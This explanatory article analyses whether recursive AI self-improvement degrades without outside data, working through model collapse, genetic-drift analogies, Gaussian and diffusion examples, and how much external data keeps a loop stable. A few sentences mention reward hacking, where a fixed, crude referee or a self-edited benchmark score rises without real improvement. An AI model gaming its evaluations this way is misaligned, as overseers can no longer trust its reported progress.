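# Does AI self-improvement become unstable without outside correction?

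## The claim and the terms it uses

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to make its successor, which in turn helps to make the next. The system may write the text its successor trains on, or edit its own program, instructions or memory. Each round is called a generation. Researchers disagree about where this leads. An old expectation is that every generation makes the next improvement easier. A newer claim is that without correction from outside the system, its outputs become less varied and their average drifts away from the truth.

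### Where the claim comes from

The expectation of ever-faster improvement goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). The statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in his essay *Technological Singularity*, including Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. That proviso concerns obedience, and Good sets no condition in the passage on how the machine would find out that a new design is better than the old one.

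*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) updates Good's argument by treating a whole research operation, including its people and procedures, as a feedback circuit. The gain is how much a stronger system raises later research productivity, the delay is the time before that benefit returns, and a third quantity measures how much harder further progress becomes. Some of the potential gain may be lost in generating, evaluating, training and deploying a successor.

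Experiments raised doubts about the loop. In May 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each generation of models trains on the output of the last, the models lose rare cases first, then most of their variety. They called this model collapse, and *Nature* published their study in July 2024. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues described similar "self-consuming" loops in July 2023. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse does not follow if the original data stay in the training set.

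In January 2026, Hector Zenil of King's College London turned the doubt into a general claim. In the first version of *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) argued that a system trained increasingly on its own output must degenerate, whatever its architecture. He named two failure modes. "Entropy decay" is the loss of diversity that comes from learning on finite samples, and "variance amplification" is the random drift of the model's average once outside data no longer correct it. He concluded that current generative AI cannot produce Good's intelligence explosion on its own.

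Popular accounts went further. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) presented the paper as showing that self-training is futile. In reply, Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* quoted Zenil's revised text, which limits the result to loops whose outside signal fades to nothing. Whether the claim matters in practice therefore depends on which loops lose their outside signal.

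### A model as a probability distribution

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution that assigns a probability to every output it could produce. For example, a toy model Q might issue one-word weather forecasts, with "sun" half the time, "rain" a quarter of the time and "snow" a quarter of the time.

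**Entropy** measures how widely a model spreads its probability. The formula is H(Q) = −Σ Q(x) log₂ Q(x), where the sum runs over all outputs x. The toy model has an entropy of 1.5 bits, while a model that always outputs "sun" has zero.

**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how poorly a second distribution R approximates Q: KL(Q‖R) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/R(x)]. If R assigns probability 1/4 to "sun", 1/4 to "rain" and 1/2 to "snow", the divergence is 0.25 bits. It is zero only when R equals Q, and infinite when R assigns zero probability to an outcome that is possible under Q.

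**Variance** applies to outputs that are numbers, and the term can mislead because it has two senses here. Suppose a model forecasts 18 degrees half of the time and 22 degrees the other half. Its average is 20 and its variance, the mean squared distance from that average, is 4. If many laboratories each draw 100 forecasts from this model and fit a successor to them, the successors' averages will differ by chance, with a variance of 4/100 = 0.04, or a typical error of 0.2 degrees. Zenil's "variance amplification" is growth in this scatter of averages, which can grow during collapse even as the variance inside each model shrinks.

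The **external share**, α, is the fraction of a generation's training target that comes from outside the model. If people wrote 100 of 1,000 training texts and the model wrote the rest, α is 0.1. Zenil writes the target as αP + (1 − α)Q, where P is the true distribution and Q is the model's. Suppose the true frequency of "snow" is 0.25, but the model never produces the word. The target then gives "snow" a probability of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the successor can learn the word again, which it couldn't do if α were zero.

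### Why perfect self-imitation changes nothing

Standard training adjusts a successor R so that the training data become as probable as possible. An output x costs −log₂ R(x), which is small when R expected it. If the data come from Q, the average cost is

−Σ Q(x) log₂ R(x) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R).

The identity follows from adding and subtracting log₂ Q(x) inside the sum. In the toy case, the cross-entropy is 1.75 bits: 1.5 bits of entropy plus 0.25 bits of divergence. Training can reduce only the divergence, because R does not appear in the entropy term. The divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when R = Q. A model trained perfectly on Q is therefore a copy of Q, and repeating this for a thousand generations would leave the model unchanged.

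So the mere fact that a model trains on its own output explains neither collapse nor progress. Something must break the imitation.

Sampling error is one such thing, because a successor is trained on a finite number of Q's outputs rather than on Q itself. The probability that ten forecasts from the toy model contain no "snow" is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, and a successor that copies the frequencies in such a sample will never forecast snow.

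Model error arises when the successor cannot represent Q or when training stops short of the best fit. If the design of R forces "sun" and "rain" to be equally likely, its closest fit to Q is 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The entropy is then 1.56 bits, slightly more than before, so model error does not always reduce diversity.

Selection deliberately changes the target. Zenil describes it as putting a weight w(x) on each output, after which the best successor reproduces the reweighted distribution. Suppose a filter keeps every "sun" and half of the other forecasts. The new target is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and entropy falls to about 1.25 bits even without sampling error. Whether this is harm or improvement depends on where the weights come from. If they come from weather records, and two days in three are sunny, the model has become more accurate. If they come from the model's own confidence, the step is sharpening,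 which moves probability towards answers that the model already rates highly. Entropy falls by the same amount in both cases, so a loss of diversity doesn't by itself prove damage.

Outside information can also enter directly as new data. Unlike sampling error, which has no consistent direction, new data pulls the model towards P each time it arrives.

### Closed loops and autonomous loops

A loop is closed when the system itself supplies all of the training targets, evidence and judgement. R-Zero, a training scheme for mathematical reasoning, comes close. One copy of a model writes questions, another answers each one several times, and the most frequent answer is treated as correct. If the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, it is trained on that wrong answer.

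In an externally evaluated loop, the model also produces the candidates, but it does not control how they are judged. In self-play at Go, the program generates every game, and the rules determine who won. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter how high a probability the model assigns it.

A third kind of loop forms explicit hypotheses and tests them. A model that has seen 1, 4, 9 and 16 may learn which number tends to come next, while a system that writes down the rule n² can compute the fiftieth term and compare it with a case it has never seen. Zenil favours this approach because many mechanisms can fit the same observations and then disagree elsewhere, so he argues that matching a distribution does not identify the process behind it. He proposes searching over short programs that could have generated the data. This kind of loop can still go wrong if the system grades its hypotheses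 by its own predictions, because the loop is then closed again. The system needs a test whose result is not determined by its current state.

For the purposes of collapse, a loop is open if it receives information from outside, whether or not people take part. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, instead defines "closed loop" by autonomy, as a system that generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. A theorem prover that runs unattended for a month is closed by that definition but open in the sense that matters for collapse, because the proof checker keeps supplying verdicts from outside. A robot laboratory that measures its own samples is open for the same reason. A loop can also stay closed when people approve every generation by hand, if all they do is read the model's account of its own progress and sign it off.

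The first version of Zenil's paper treated autonomy and closure as the same thing. It called a vanishing α the "autonomy requirement" of recursive self-improvement, as though a system without human supervisors had to train on its own output alone. Web Directions objects that today's working self-improvement uses unit tests, proof checkers and graders, and that nobody is building the loop the theorem describes. The first point is sound, but the second is too strong, since R-Zero and similar schemes take their questions and labels from the model.

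Zenil's answer to the example of game-playing programs is that Go has a perfect referee, while open-ended language and reasoning do not. A referee that is a learned model may get worse along with the system it judges. A fixed but crude referee encourages reward hacking, in which the score rises without the achievement it was meant to measure. An external judgment can therefore be independent of the model and still be wrong.

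Counting data also understates what a checker contributes. If α counts texts, a loop that trains only on model-written proofs has an α of zero, even though the checker has reshaped the training target in every generation. Zenil's first version described self-play as a case where α is zero. His revision treats fixed axioms and unchanging verifiers as a lasting outside signal, so the theorem doesn't cover loops that use them. How widely the claim applies depends heavily on that choice. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, that no practical system needs to run one, and that no one has established the minimum outside grounding needed.

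### Four outcomes behind the word "unstable"

An unstable loop in Good's argument would be one that improves at an accelerating rate, but in the debate about collapse "unstable" covers several kinds of failure that need different remedies.

Stagnation means that the loop keeps running but the model doesn't improve. After fifty generations, the toy model still forecasts sun, rain and snow in the original proportions, as it would if each generation copied the last perfectly. Loss of diversity means that the model no longer forecasts snow, even if its remaining forecasts are sensible.

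Drift is a random walk of the average. With a typical error of 0.2 degrees per generation, and the spread inside the model held constant, the average will typically be about 1.4 degrees from its start after fifty generations, in an unpredictable direction. In runaway error, each generation's error enlarges the next one's. A bias of one degree that grows by 10% per generation would exceed 100 degrees by the fiftieth, if the model could output such numbers. Chen and colleagues describe a mechanism that could start runaway error. When reward depends on a model's confidence, training most strongly reinforces the mistakes the model is most confident about. Zenil's two failure modes, loss of diversity and drift, are not runaway error, because in his analysis the force that pulled the average back is gone but nothing pushes the average away.

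One recent experiment shows how easily these outcomes can be confused. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and measured its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at round 4, levelled off, and began to decline at round 9. A team would have reported self-improvement if it had stopped at the peak, or stagnation if it had stopped at round 8. Policy entropy and two measures of textual variety fluctuated but did not reveal the decline, so a check on diversity alone would have missed it. A single run of one model cannot show how common this pattern is.

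Wang and colleagues propose an early warning based on the identity above. They fit a small model to the previous round's data and measure how much higher its average loss is on the new round's data. With an exact fit, the difference equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. In their run, it reached zero at round 3, one round before the peak. They interpret zero as a sign that the loop has nothing new to learn, but the two terms can also cancel. If the toy model moves from 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/2, 0, the divergence is 0.5 bits and entropy falls by 0.5 bits, so the measure is zero in the same round that "snow" disappears.

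Different kinds of evidence can settle different questions. An exact calculation on a simple model gives the rate of decay under assumptions that a language model may not meet. Retraining experiments test actual networks, although a result of "no collapse" holds only for the generations that researchers ran, and a single run cannot separate drift from a steady bias. Experiments with a checker can show that a particular signal supports improvement over a stretch of training, but not where the improvement would end. Agents that edit themselves are usually judged by a benchmark score, which can rise through reward hacking as well as through better work, so a test that played no part in the editing is stronger evidence. Deployed systems provide the most realistic evidence, but it is the hardest to interpret because their makers mix human text, filtered model output and human ratings, and tuning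 on human preferences can narrow a model's outputs even without recursion.

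## What repeated resampling does to diversity and to the average

Two models give the effect of sampling error exactly. Both are closed loops with replacement, so each successor learns only from the latest model's outputs and α stays at zero. One has a finite list of outcomes, such as words, and the other produces numbers that follow a bell curve. Neither contains a neural network, so they isolate the effect of finite samples.

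### A finite list of outcomes

The weather model from earlier forecasts "sun" half the time and "rain" and "snow" a quarter of the time each. In each round, we draw N forecasts from the current model, and their frequencies become the next model's probabilities.

A convenient measure of diversity is the chance that two independent outputs differ, V = 1 − Σ qᵢ², where qᵢ is the probability of outcome i. For the weather model, V = 1 − (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16) = 0.625. Both V and entropy are zero when a model has only one output left, but only V follows an exact law of decay.

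To find that law, pick two outputs from the successor. Since the successor copies the frequencies in the sample, this is the same as picking two of the N sampled forecasts, with repeats allowed. With probability 1/N, both picks land on the same forecast and cannot differ. Otherwise they are separate draws from the old model, which differ with probability V. So

E[V after one generation] = (1 − 1/N) V, and E[V after t generations] = (1 − 1/N)ᵗ V.

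With ten forecasts per generation (N = 10), expected diversity falls from 0.625 to 0.5625 in one step. With N = 100, it falls by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations. With N = 1,000, it halves in about 693. The revised version of Zenil's paper, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), contains the same per-generation factor. It also explains that claiming a fixed loss of entropy in every generation would be too strong, because each generation removes a fraction of the remaining diversity, so the loss shrinks towards zero as the model approaches a single output.

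The law describes an average over many runs, so V can rise in a single run. For example, if ten draws give four "sun", three "rain" and three "snow", V rises to 0.66. Expected entropy also falls, because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, but it does not fall by a constant factor.

Nothing in this process favours one outcome over another. The expected frequency of "snow" in the next generation is exactly its present frequency. What changes is the scatter around that expectation. Because the expected value of each qᵢ stays fixed, the expected value of qᵢ² is its starting value plus the variance of qᵢ across runs. Summing over outcomes gives

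E[V after t generations] = V at the start − Σ Var(qᵢ).

The diversity that runs lose on average therefore equals the differences that build up between them. With a fixed sample size, every run eventually settles permanently on a single output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the chance of ending on a given outcome equals its original probability. If 1,000 laboratories started from the weather model, about 500 would end up always forecasting "sun", 250 "rain" and 250 "snow". Their pooled forecasts would still have the original proportions, although no single laboratory's forecasts would.

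### Rare outcomes go first

An outcome of probability p is missing from N draws with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and once lost, it cannot return without outside data. When p = 1/N, the chance of losing it is 36.6% for N = 100 and 36.8% for N = 1,000, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows.

Rare outcomes can therefore disappear long before overall diversity declines much. With a million draws per generation, V takes about 693,000 generations to halve, but a word expected to appear once in those draws has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation. Losing that word barely changes V, because V depends on squared probabilities, and the square of such a small probability is negligible. A team that monitored only V could fail to notice the loss of much of the model's rare vocabulary.

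Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that an outcome that occurred λ times in the original data has a chance of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k) of surviving k generations. A word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations, and a word that occurred 1,000 times has at least the same chance of surviving 1,000. For a word that occurred once in a large sample, their formula gives a survival chance of about 63% after one generation, 47% after two and 16% after ten. The decline slows because the surviving words tend to be those whose counts happened to rise.

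The earlier paper *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), by Mohamed El Amine Seddik and colleagues, studies a more drastic outcome, "total collapse", which it defines as convergence to a single token (a word or word fragment that a language model handles as a unit). For two outcomes with initial probabilities p and 1 − p, the chance that both remain after k generations is at least 4p(1 − p)(1 − 1/N)ᵏ, which contains the decay factor for V. If the outcomes start equally likely and N is 100, there is at least a 50% chance that both remain after 68 generations.

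Suresh and colleagues object that a result about total collapse reveals little about earlier losses, since total collapse takes on the order of a million generations when N is a million. They compared their own bounds with simulations on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, using a million tokens per generation. The bounds stayed close to the number of surviving words, even for models that took preceding words into account, a case the proof does not cover. They conclude that relatively frequent words and phrases may take a very large number of generations to disappear. This is reassuring about common language, but ordinary text also contains many words that occur only once or twice.

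### The likeness to genetic drift

Population geneticists use the same mathematics in the Wright–Fisher model, where a population has a fixed size and each generation is drawn at random, with replacement, from the gene variants of the last. The model has no selection or mutation, yet one variant eventually takes over, because chance fluctuations accumulate and a lost variant cannot return. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws the parallel with language models and describes it as largely overlooked. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, lists several groups that found the parallel independently. His simulation reproduces the decay law for V, which geneticists call heterozygosity, to within 0.5%.

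In this comparison, the "population" is the set of training samples, not the number of models. A thousand models that each train on their own 100 outputs would each lose diversity at the rate for N = 100. The formulas also assume independent draws, but words in running text depend on one another, so a corpus of a million words can behave like a much smaller sample.

Under pure drift, a word disappears by chance alone, so the outputs that survive collapse are not necessarily better than those that were lost.

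*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) extends the calculation to n-gram models, which predict each word from the n − 1 words before it by counting past continuations. With n = 1, only word frequencies matter, and replacing the whole corpus with model output is exactly the Wright–Fisher process. The paper also covers partial replacement, where a batch of M words replaces a fraction r of the corpus. The variance of the change in a word's frequency μ is then r²μ(1 − μ)/M. Replacing a tenth of the corpus therefore slows the loss of V a hundredfold compared with replacing all of it with a batch of the same size. The loss continues because the new text still comes from the model.

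With longer contexts, distinctive phrases can disappear while every individual word survives. To illustrate the theorems, Riis fitted a three-word model to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and ran the loop for ten generations of 120,000 tokens, with five independent repeats. Rare contexts vanished, the model relied on shorter ones, and its prose became more generic. When the corpus is infinitely large, sampling noise disappears and every self-consistent n-gram distribution, however varied, reproduces itself exactly.

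Trained networks can collapse more slowly or faster than the Wright–Fisher model predicts. Gilestro put several through the same loop. Those that generated sequences collapsed more slowly because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image network trained on handwritten digits collapsed faster because it concentrated on its most common types of output. Without real data, its output went from thirty types to one within fifteen generations. Adding a single parameter to the simulation reproduced each pattern, a small mutation rate for the slower collapse and a sharpening factor for the faster one.

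A network that spreads probability widely collapses more slowly, but it may keep every type of output in the wrong proportions. A count of surviving types would not detect this, so Gilestro measures such networks by the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model.

### A bell curve refitted to its own output

Now suppose a model's temperature forecasts follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². In each generation, we draw M forecasts and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which makes the sample as probable as possible, as standard language-model training does. The fitted mean is the sample average x̄, and the fitted variance is the forecasts' average squared distance from x̄.

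For any sample, the following identity holds:

(1/M) Σ (xⱼ − μ)² = (1/M) Σ (xⱼ − x̄)² + (x̄ − μ)².

The left side averages σ². The right side is the fitted variance plus the squared distance the mean has moved. That squared distance averages σ²/M, the variance of a mean of M draws, so the fitted variance must average σ²(1 − 1/M). On average, each generation thus splits the old variance between the spread that stays in the model and the movement of its mean.

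Repeating the step gives an expected variance inside the model of

σ²(1 − 1/M)ᵗ

after t generations. Meanwhile the mean moves a little in each generation, in a random direction, and the variance of each step is 1/M of the model's variance at the time. Adding up the steps gives a variance of the fitted mean across runs of

σ²[1 − (1 − 1/M)ᵗ].

The two expressions always sum to σ². The values below are for M = 100 and a starting spread of 2 degrees, so σ² = 4.

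| Generation | Expected variance inside the model | Variance of the mean across runs | Typical distance of the mean from its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 degrees |
| 10 | 3.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 degrees |
| 50 | 2.42 | 1.58 | 1.26 degrees |
| 100 | 1.46 | 2.54 | 1.59 degrees |
| 500 | 0.03 | 3.97 | 1.99 degrees |

After 100 generations, about 37% of the variance remains inside the model and 63% has become drift. Zenil's two failure modes, entropy decay and variance amplification, are one process here. The forecasts within each run become more alike, while different runs settle on different temperatures.

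In this model, sampling alone typically moves the mean only a limited distance. As the distribution narrows, samples lie closer together, so the mean moves less with each generation. Its typical distance from its starting value never exceeds 2 degrees, an ordinary deviation for a single forecast at the start. If the spread had stayed at 2 degrees, the typical distance would have been about 4.5 degrees after 500 generations and still growing.

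Expected variance overstates the diversity of most runs because a few high-variance runs raise the average. In the median run, only about 13% of the original variance remains after 100 generations.

### When drift has no ceiling

The best-known theorem about this loop, by Shumailov and colleagues, is more alarming. The original data can have any distribution, as long as the sample variance is not zero. Each generation fits a Gaussian to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, using unbiased estimates of the mean and variance. The variance then tends to zero with probability 1, and the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the original distribution grows without limit. For two one-dimensional Gaussians, this distance is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations.

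The mean can drift without limit because the variance estimate is unbiased. It divides the sum of squares by M − 1 instead of M, which cancels the average shrinkage. The expected variance inside the model therefore stays at σ² in every generation, while the variance of the mean across runs is σ²t/M. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* gives a close approximation of their sum, σ²(1 + t/M). With M = 100, the variance of the mean reaches σ² at generation 100 and 100σ² at generation 10,000.

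The variance vanishes in every run, but its expected value never changes because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original, so such fluctuations gradually shrink the variance in a typical run. With M = 100, the median run retains about 36% of its variance after 100 generations. A few runs with very large variances keep the average at σ². The means of these runs take large steps, which also accounts for the unlimited expected distance.

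Suresh and colleagues show that the mean settles at a finite value in every run, because the variance that drives its movement shrinks towards zero. They also show that the variance tends to zero under maximum likelihood. The expected squared distance then approaches 2σ², with σ² from the displaced mean and σ² from the lost spread. The theorem's conclusion about diversity therefore still holds with this estimator, but the expected distance no longer grows without limit. As far as sampling error is concerned, this bounded result is the closer analogy for systems trained by maximum likelihood.

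Other errors can remove the ceiling. Suppose training also shifts the mean by a random amount in each generation, perhaps because of randomness in the optimisation, and the standard deviation of these shifts, τ, does not shrink as the model narrows. If the shifts are independent and average zero, they add tτ² to the variance of the mean after t generations. With τ = 0.1 degrees, they add only 1 square degree after 100 generations, but after 10,000 they add 100, and the typical distance is about 10 degrees. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* proves more generally that, for models that preserve their mean and covariance on average, extra errors uncorrelated with the sampling error add their expected squares to the minimum expected distance.

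Restoring diversity artificially has a similar effect. A developer might widen the bell curve after every generation, or raise a language model's sampling temperature, which makes its outputs more random, but neither step adds information about the truth. If the spread is reset to σ each time, the mean's random steps don't shrink, and its variance grows by σ²/M per generation without limit. The outputs can then look diverse while their average gets steadily worse.

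### How fast the spread disappears

Suresh and colleagues also put an upper limit on how long the bell curve can take to collapse. The probability that the standard deviation still exceeds ε after k generations is at most (σ₀/ε) exp(−k/(4M − 1)), where σ₀ is the initial standard deviation. By this formula, at least 95% of runs fall below a tenth of their original spread within about 2,100 generations when M = 100, and within about 21,200 when M = 1,000. The actual collapse usually comes sooner. Essentially the same bound holds for an equal mixture of two bell curves fitted by an approximate form of maximum likelihood.

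The time to collapse grows in proportion to the sample size. A loop that trains on millions of independent outputs should therefore lose very little of its overall spread to sampling error in ten or twenty generations, although it may lose many rare outcomes. If a real system loses much of its overall spread in that time, either its effective sample is much smaller than it seems or another kind of error is causing the loss.

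Increasing the sample size every generation can preserve diversity indefinitely. In the finite-list model, expected V stays above zero in the long run only if the sum of 1/N over all generations is finite. Doubling the sample each time, starting from 100, gives 1/100 + 1/200 + 1/400 + …, which adds up to 0.02, so about 98% of V survives. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives the matching result for estimating the mean of a Gaussian. If the sample starts at size n and doubles each time, the final error is 2/n, compared with 1/n for training on real data alone.

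A sample size that starts at 100 exceeds 100 million by the twentieth doubling. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* notes that growth only has to be faster than linear, and suggests that quadratic growth might be enough. Even linear growth would be ample in practice. With samples of 100, 200, 300 and so on, V still tends to zero, but it takes roughly 10³⁰ generations to halve.

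### Errors that more samples do not remove

Larger samples do not remove model error. But if the only fault is that the model cannot represent the data exactly, the damage happens just once, as Shumailov and colleagues point out. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks loses the two separate peaks in the first generation. The next model is then fitted to data from a single bell curve, which it can copy perfectly.

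Damage accumulates when every generation repeats the same distortion. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* analyses a fitting method designed to favor simple curves, even if they match the data slightly less well. Even with unlimited samples, each fit removes more of the fine detail, and the average model can be described with fewer and fewer basic shapes.

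Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, are closer to current practice. During training, noise is gradually added to real images, and a network learns to reverse the process. The reversal becomes numerically unstable just before the noise reaches zero, so standard methods stop slightly early, at a small time t₀. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that stopping early is enough to make a recursively trained model drift away from its original data, even if the network learns perfectly and the sampling is exact.

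Stopping early leaves a little noise in the output. In effect, each generation turns a value x into

e^(−t₀/2) x + √(1 − e^(−t₀)) z,

where z is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The next generation treats the result as clean data and adds more noise. In a closed loop, k generations have the same effect as one generation with a stopping time of kt₀. The mean shrinks towards 0, the variance moves towards 1, and the distribution approaches a standard Gaussian, which is pure noise.

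Suppose the data form two equal clusters centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two peaks remain as long as kt₀ is less than log(1 + 2² − 0.5²), or about 1.56. If t₀ = 0.01, the peaks merge at generation 156.

This kind of drift always goes in the same direction, unlike a random walk. If a thousand laboratories ran the process, they would all end up with the same noise, and pooling their outputs would not recover the original data. If the data start with a variance below 1, the variance increases. A recursive loop can therefore get worse while its outputs become more random, so entropy decay is not a universal symptom of failure.

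Fresh data limit the damage but do not remove it. Khelifa and colleagues show that when a constant share α of the training data comes from outside, the loop settles at a mixture of increasingly noisy copies of the external data, in which a copy that has passed through k + 1 generations has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ. The loop degrades fine structure most, which they describe with Hermite polynomials, a family of curves that become more detailed as their degree rises. If α = 0.1 and t₀ = 0.01, one generation preserves 99.5% of the mean and 90% of the degree-20 detail. In the long run, the loop preserves 95% of the mean but only 49% of that detail.

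To fix this, they propose stopping a little later in the reversal with each generation, so that t₀ tends to zero. They prove that this eventually removes the accumulated distortion if fresh data keep arriving and there are no other errors. In a closed loop the result would be weaker, because the smoothing times add up. The schedule t₀, t₀/2, t₀/3 and so on has an infinite sum, so the outputs would still turn into noise. With t₀, t₀/4, t₀/9 and so on, the total stays below 1.65t₀, which would leave a small but permanent distortion.

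Khelifa and colleagues also trained diffusion models recursively for eight generations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The images lost fine detail, especially when the share of fresh data was small. Truncation cannot explain this loss, because it leaves noise in the images, which adds fine-grained variation. They attribute the loss to smoothing by the trained network that accumulated over generations. Truncation is enough to cause drift in theory, but the visible damage in their experiment came from errors in what the network had learned.

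## How much outside information keeps the loop stable

Outside data move a model closer to the truth, while sampling and training errors move it away. Whether the loop stays stable depends on the relative size of these effects over the whole run and on how the training procedure combines outside data with the model's own output.

### The pull towards the truth

Leave sampling error aside for now, and suppose that each successor reproduces its training target exactly. If a share α of the target comes from the true distribution P and the rest from the current model Q_t, then

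Q_{t+1} = αP + (1 − α)Q_t.

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q_{t+1} − P = (1 − α)(Q_t − P),

so each generation removes a fraction α of the remaining error. With α = 0.1, the weather model that had lost "snow" forecasts it 2.5% of the time after one generation and 4.75% after two, against a true frequency of 25%. After 22 generations, about 90% of the error is gone.

If the share changes from one generation to the next, the fraction of the initial error that remains after t generations is the product

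β_t = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − α_{t−1}).

Zenil and colleagues compare two schedules in which the share shrinks towards zero. With α_t = 1/(t+2), the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves β_t = 1/(t+1). Only 1% of the initial error remains after 99 generations, and the remainder keeps shrinking towards zero. With α_t = 1/(t+2)², the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Their product is (t+2)/[2(t+1)], which never falls below one half, so at least half of the initial error always remains. The model that started without snow would end up forecasting it 12.5% of the time.

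The difference comes from the sum of the shares, since both shares tend to zero. Because 1 − α is never larger than e^(−α), the remaining error is at most exp(−Σα_s), which tends to zero if the sum grows without limit. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … adds up to only about 0.64. When the sum is finite and no single share equals 1, part of the initial error always remains.

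A loop can recover from a bad start even if the outside share of its training data shrinks toward zero, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly. Zenil and colleagues present this as a correction to an earlier formulation, which was too strong because it required the outside share to stay above a fixed minimum.

### What noise adds

Now suppose that every generation also adds a random error with mean zero and variance v, perhaps from randomness in the optimisation. The pull multiplies the old error by 1 − α, and therefore its variance by (1 − α)². If S_t is the variance of the total error, then

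S_{t+1} = (1 − α)² S_t + v.

For a constant α, the variance stops changing when the pull removes exactly as much as the noise adds, at

S = v / [α(2 − α)].

The variance levels off at about 5.3v for α = 0.1 and about 50v for α = 0.01. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so cutting the outside share α from 10% to 1% roughly triples it, from 2.3 to 7.1 times the error that a single generation adds. With α = 0, the variance after t generations is vt, so it keeps growing without limit.

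The schedule α_t = 1/(t+2) now fails. Multiplying the recursion by (t+2)² gives

(t+2)² S_{t+1} = (t+1)² S_t + (t+2)² v,

so, starting from zero error, (t+1)² S_t equals v times the sum of the squares from 2² to (t+1)². That sum grows like t³/3, and S_t therefore grows like vt/3. At generation 100 the variance is about 34v, compared with 100v in a closed loop. The outside data still remove all of the initial error, but they become too scarce to keep up with new errors.

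Noise from finite samples can be reduced by drawing more of them. If generation t uses N_t samples, its sampling variance is roughly c/N_t, where c depends on the spread of the outputs. For small shares, the balance between pull and noise lies near c/(2N_tα_t), which tends to zero only if N_tα_t grows without limit. The product N_tα_t is the average number of outside samples in a generation. Zenil and colleagues accordingly give two conditions that together are enough for the mean squared error to vanish in the finite-list model:

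Σα_t = ∞ and N_tα_t → ∞.

In one example, the outside share of the data in generation t is α_t = 1/(t+2), and the total number of samples is N_t = (t+2)². The outside share tends to zero, but the number of outside samples rises by one each generation, and the error variance is at most about c/t for some constant c.

Keeping the loop varied takes much less. When N and α are constant, the recursion for the finite list of outcomes can be solved exactly. In the long run, expected diversity V, the chance that two outputs differ, is below its true value by the fraction

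1 / [Nα(2 − α) + (1 − α)²].

When 100 of the 1,000 samples in each generation come from outside, the model loses about 0.5% of its diversity. With an average of one outside sample per generation, it loses about a third, nearly regardless of how many samples the model itself contributes. A closed loop loses all its diversity. Accuracy suffers more than the loss of diversity suggests. The forecast frequency of snow, whose true value is 25%, is typically off by about 25 percentage points with one outside sample per generation and by about 3 with 100.

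### Keeping the old data

Those calculations assume that new outside data keep arriving and that each generation discards the old training set. Under accumulation, the original real data instead stay in the pool, each model adds its outputs, and no new outside data arrive. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, consider this more realistic, since the training sets of successive language models have grown and presumably contain both human and machine-made text.

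The effect is easiest to follow for an average. Suppose the pool starts with n real temperatures, and each generation adds n forecasts from the latest model. That model's mean is the average of the pool, so the new forecasts have the same average plus a sampling error U. At generation G the new batch is one part in G of the pool, and adding it moves the average by U/G. If the spread of the forecasts stays the same, the variance of that step is 1/G² of the first model's error variance. The total is the first model's variance multiplied by

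1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which approaches π²/6, or about 1.64.

Under replacement, each step moves the average by the whole of U, so the variance grows in proportion to G. Part of the difference between replacement and accumulation comes from accumulation's larger pool. To isolate that effect, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider training each model only on the latest model's outputs, but on as many samples as accumulation would provide. The steps then have variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the total still grows without limit, though only logarithmically. The table gives the error variance as a multiple of the first model's.

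| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing sample | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |
| Limit | none | none | π²/6 ≈ 1.64 |

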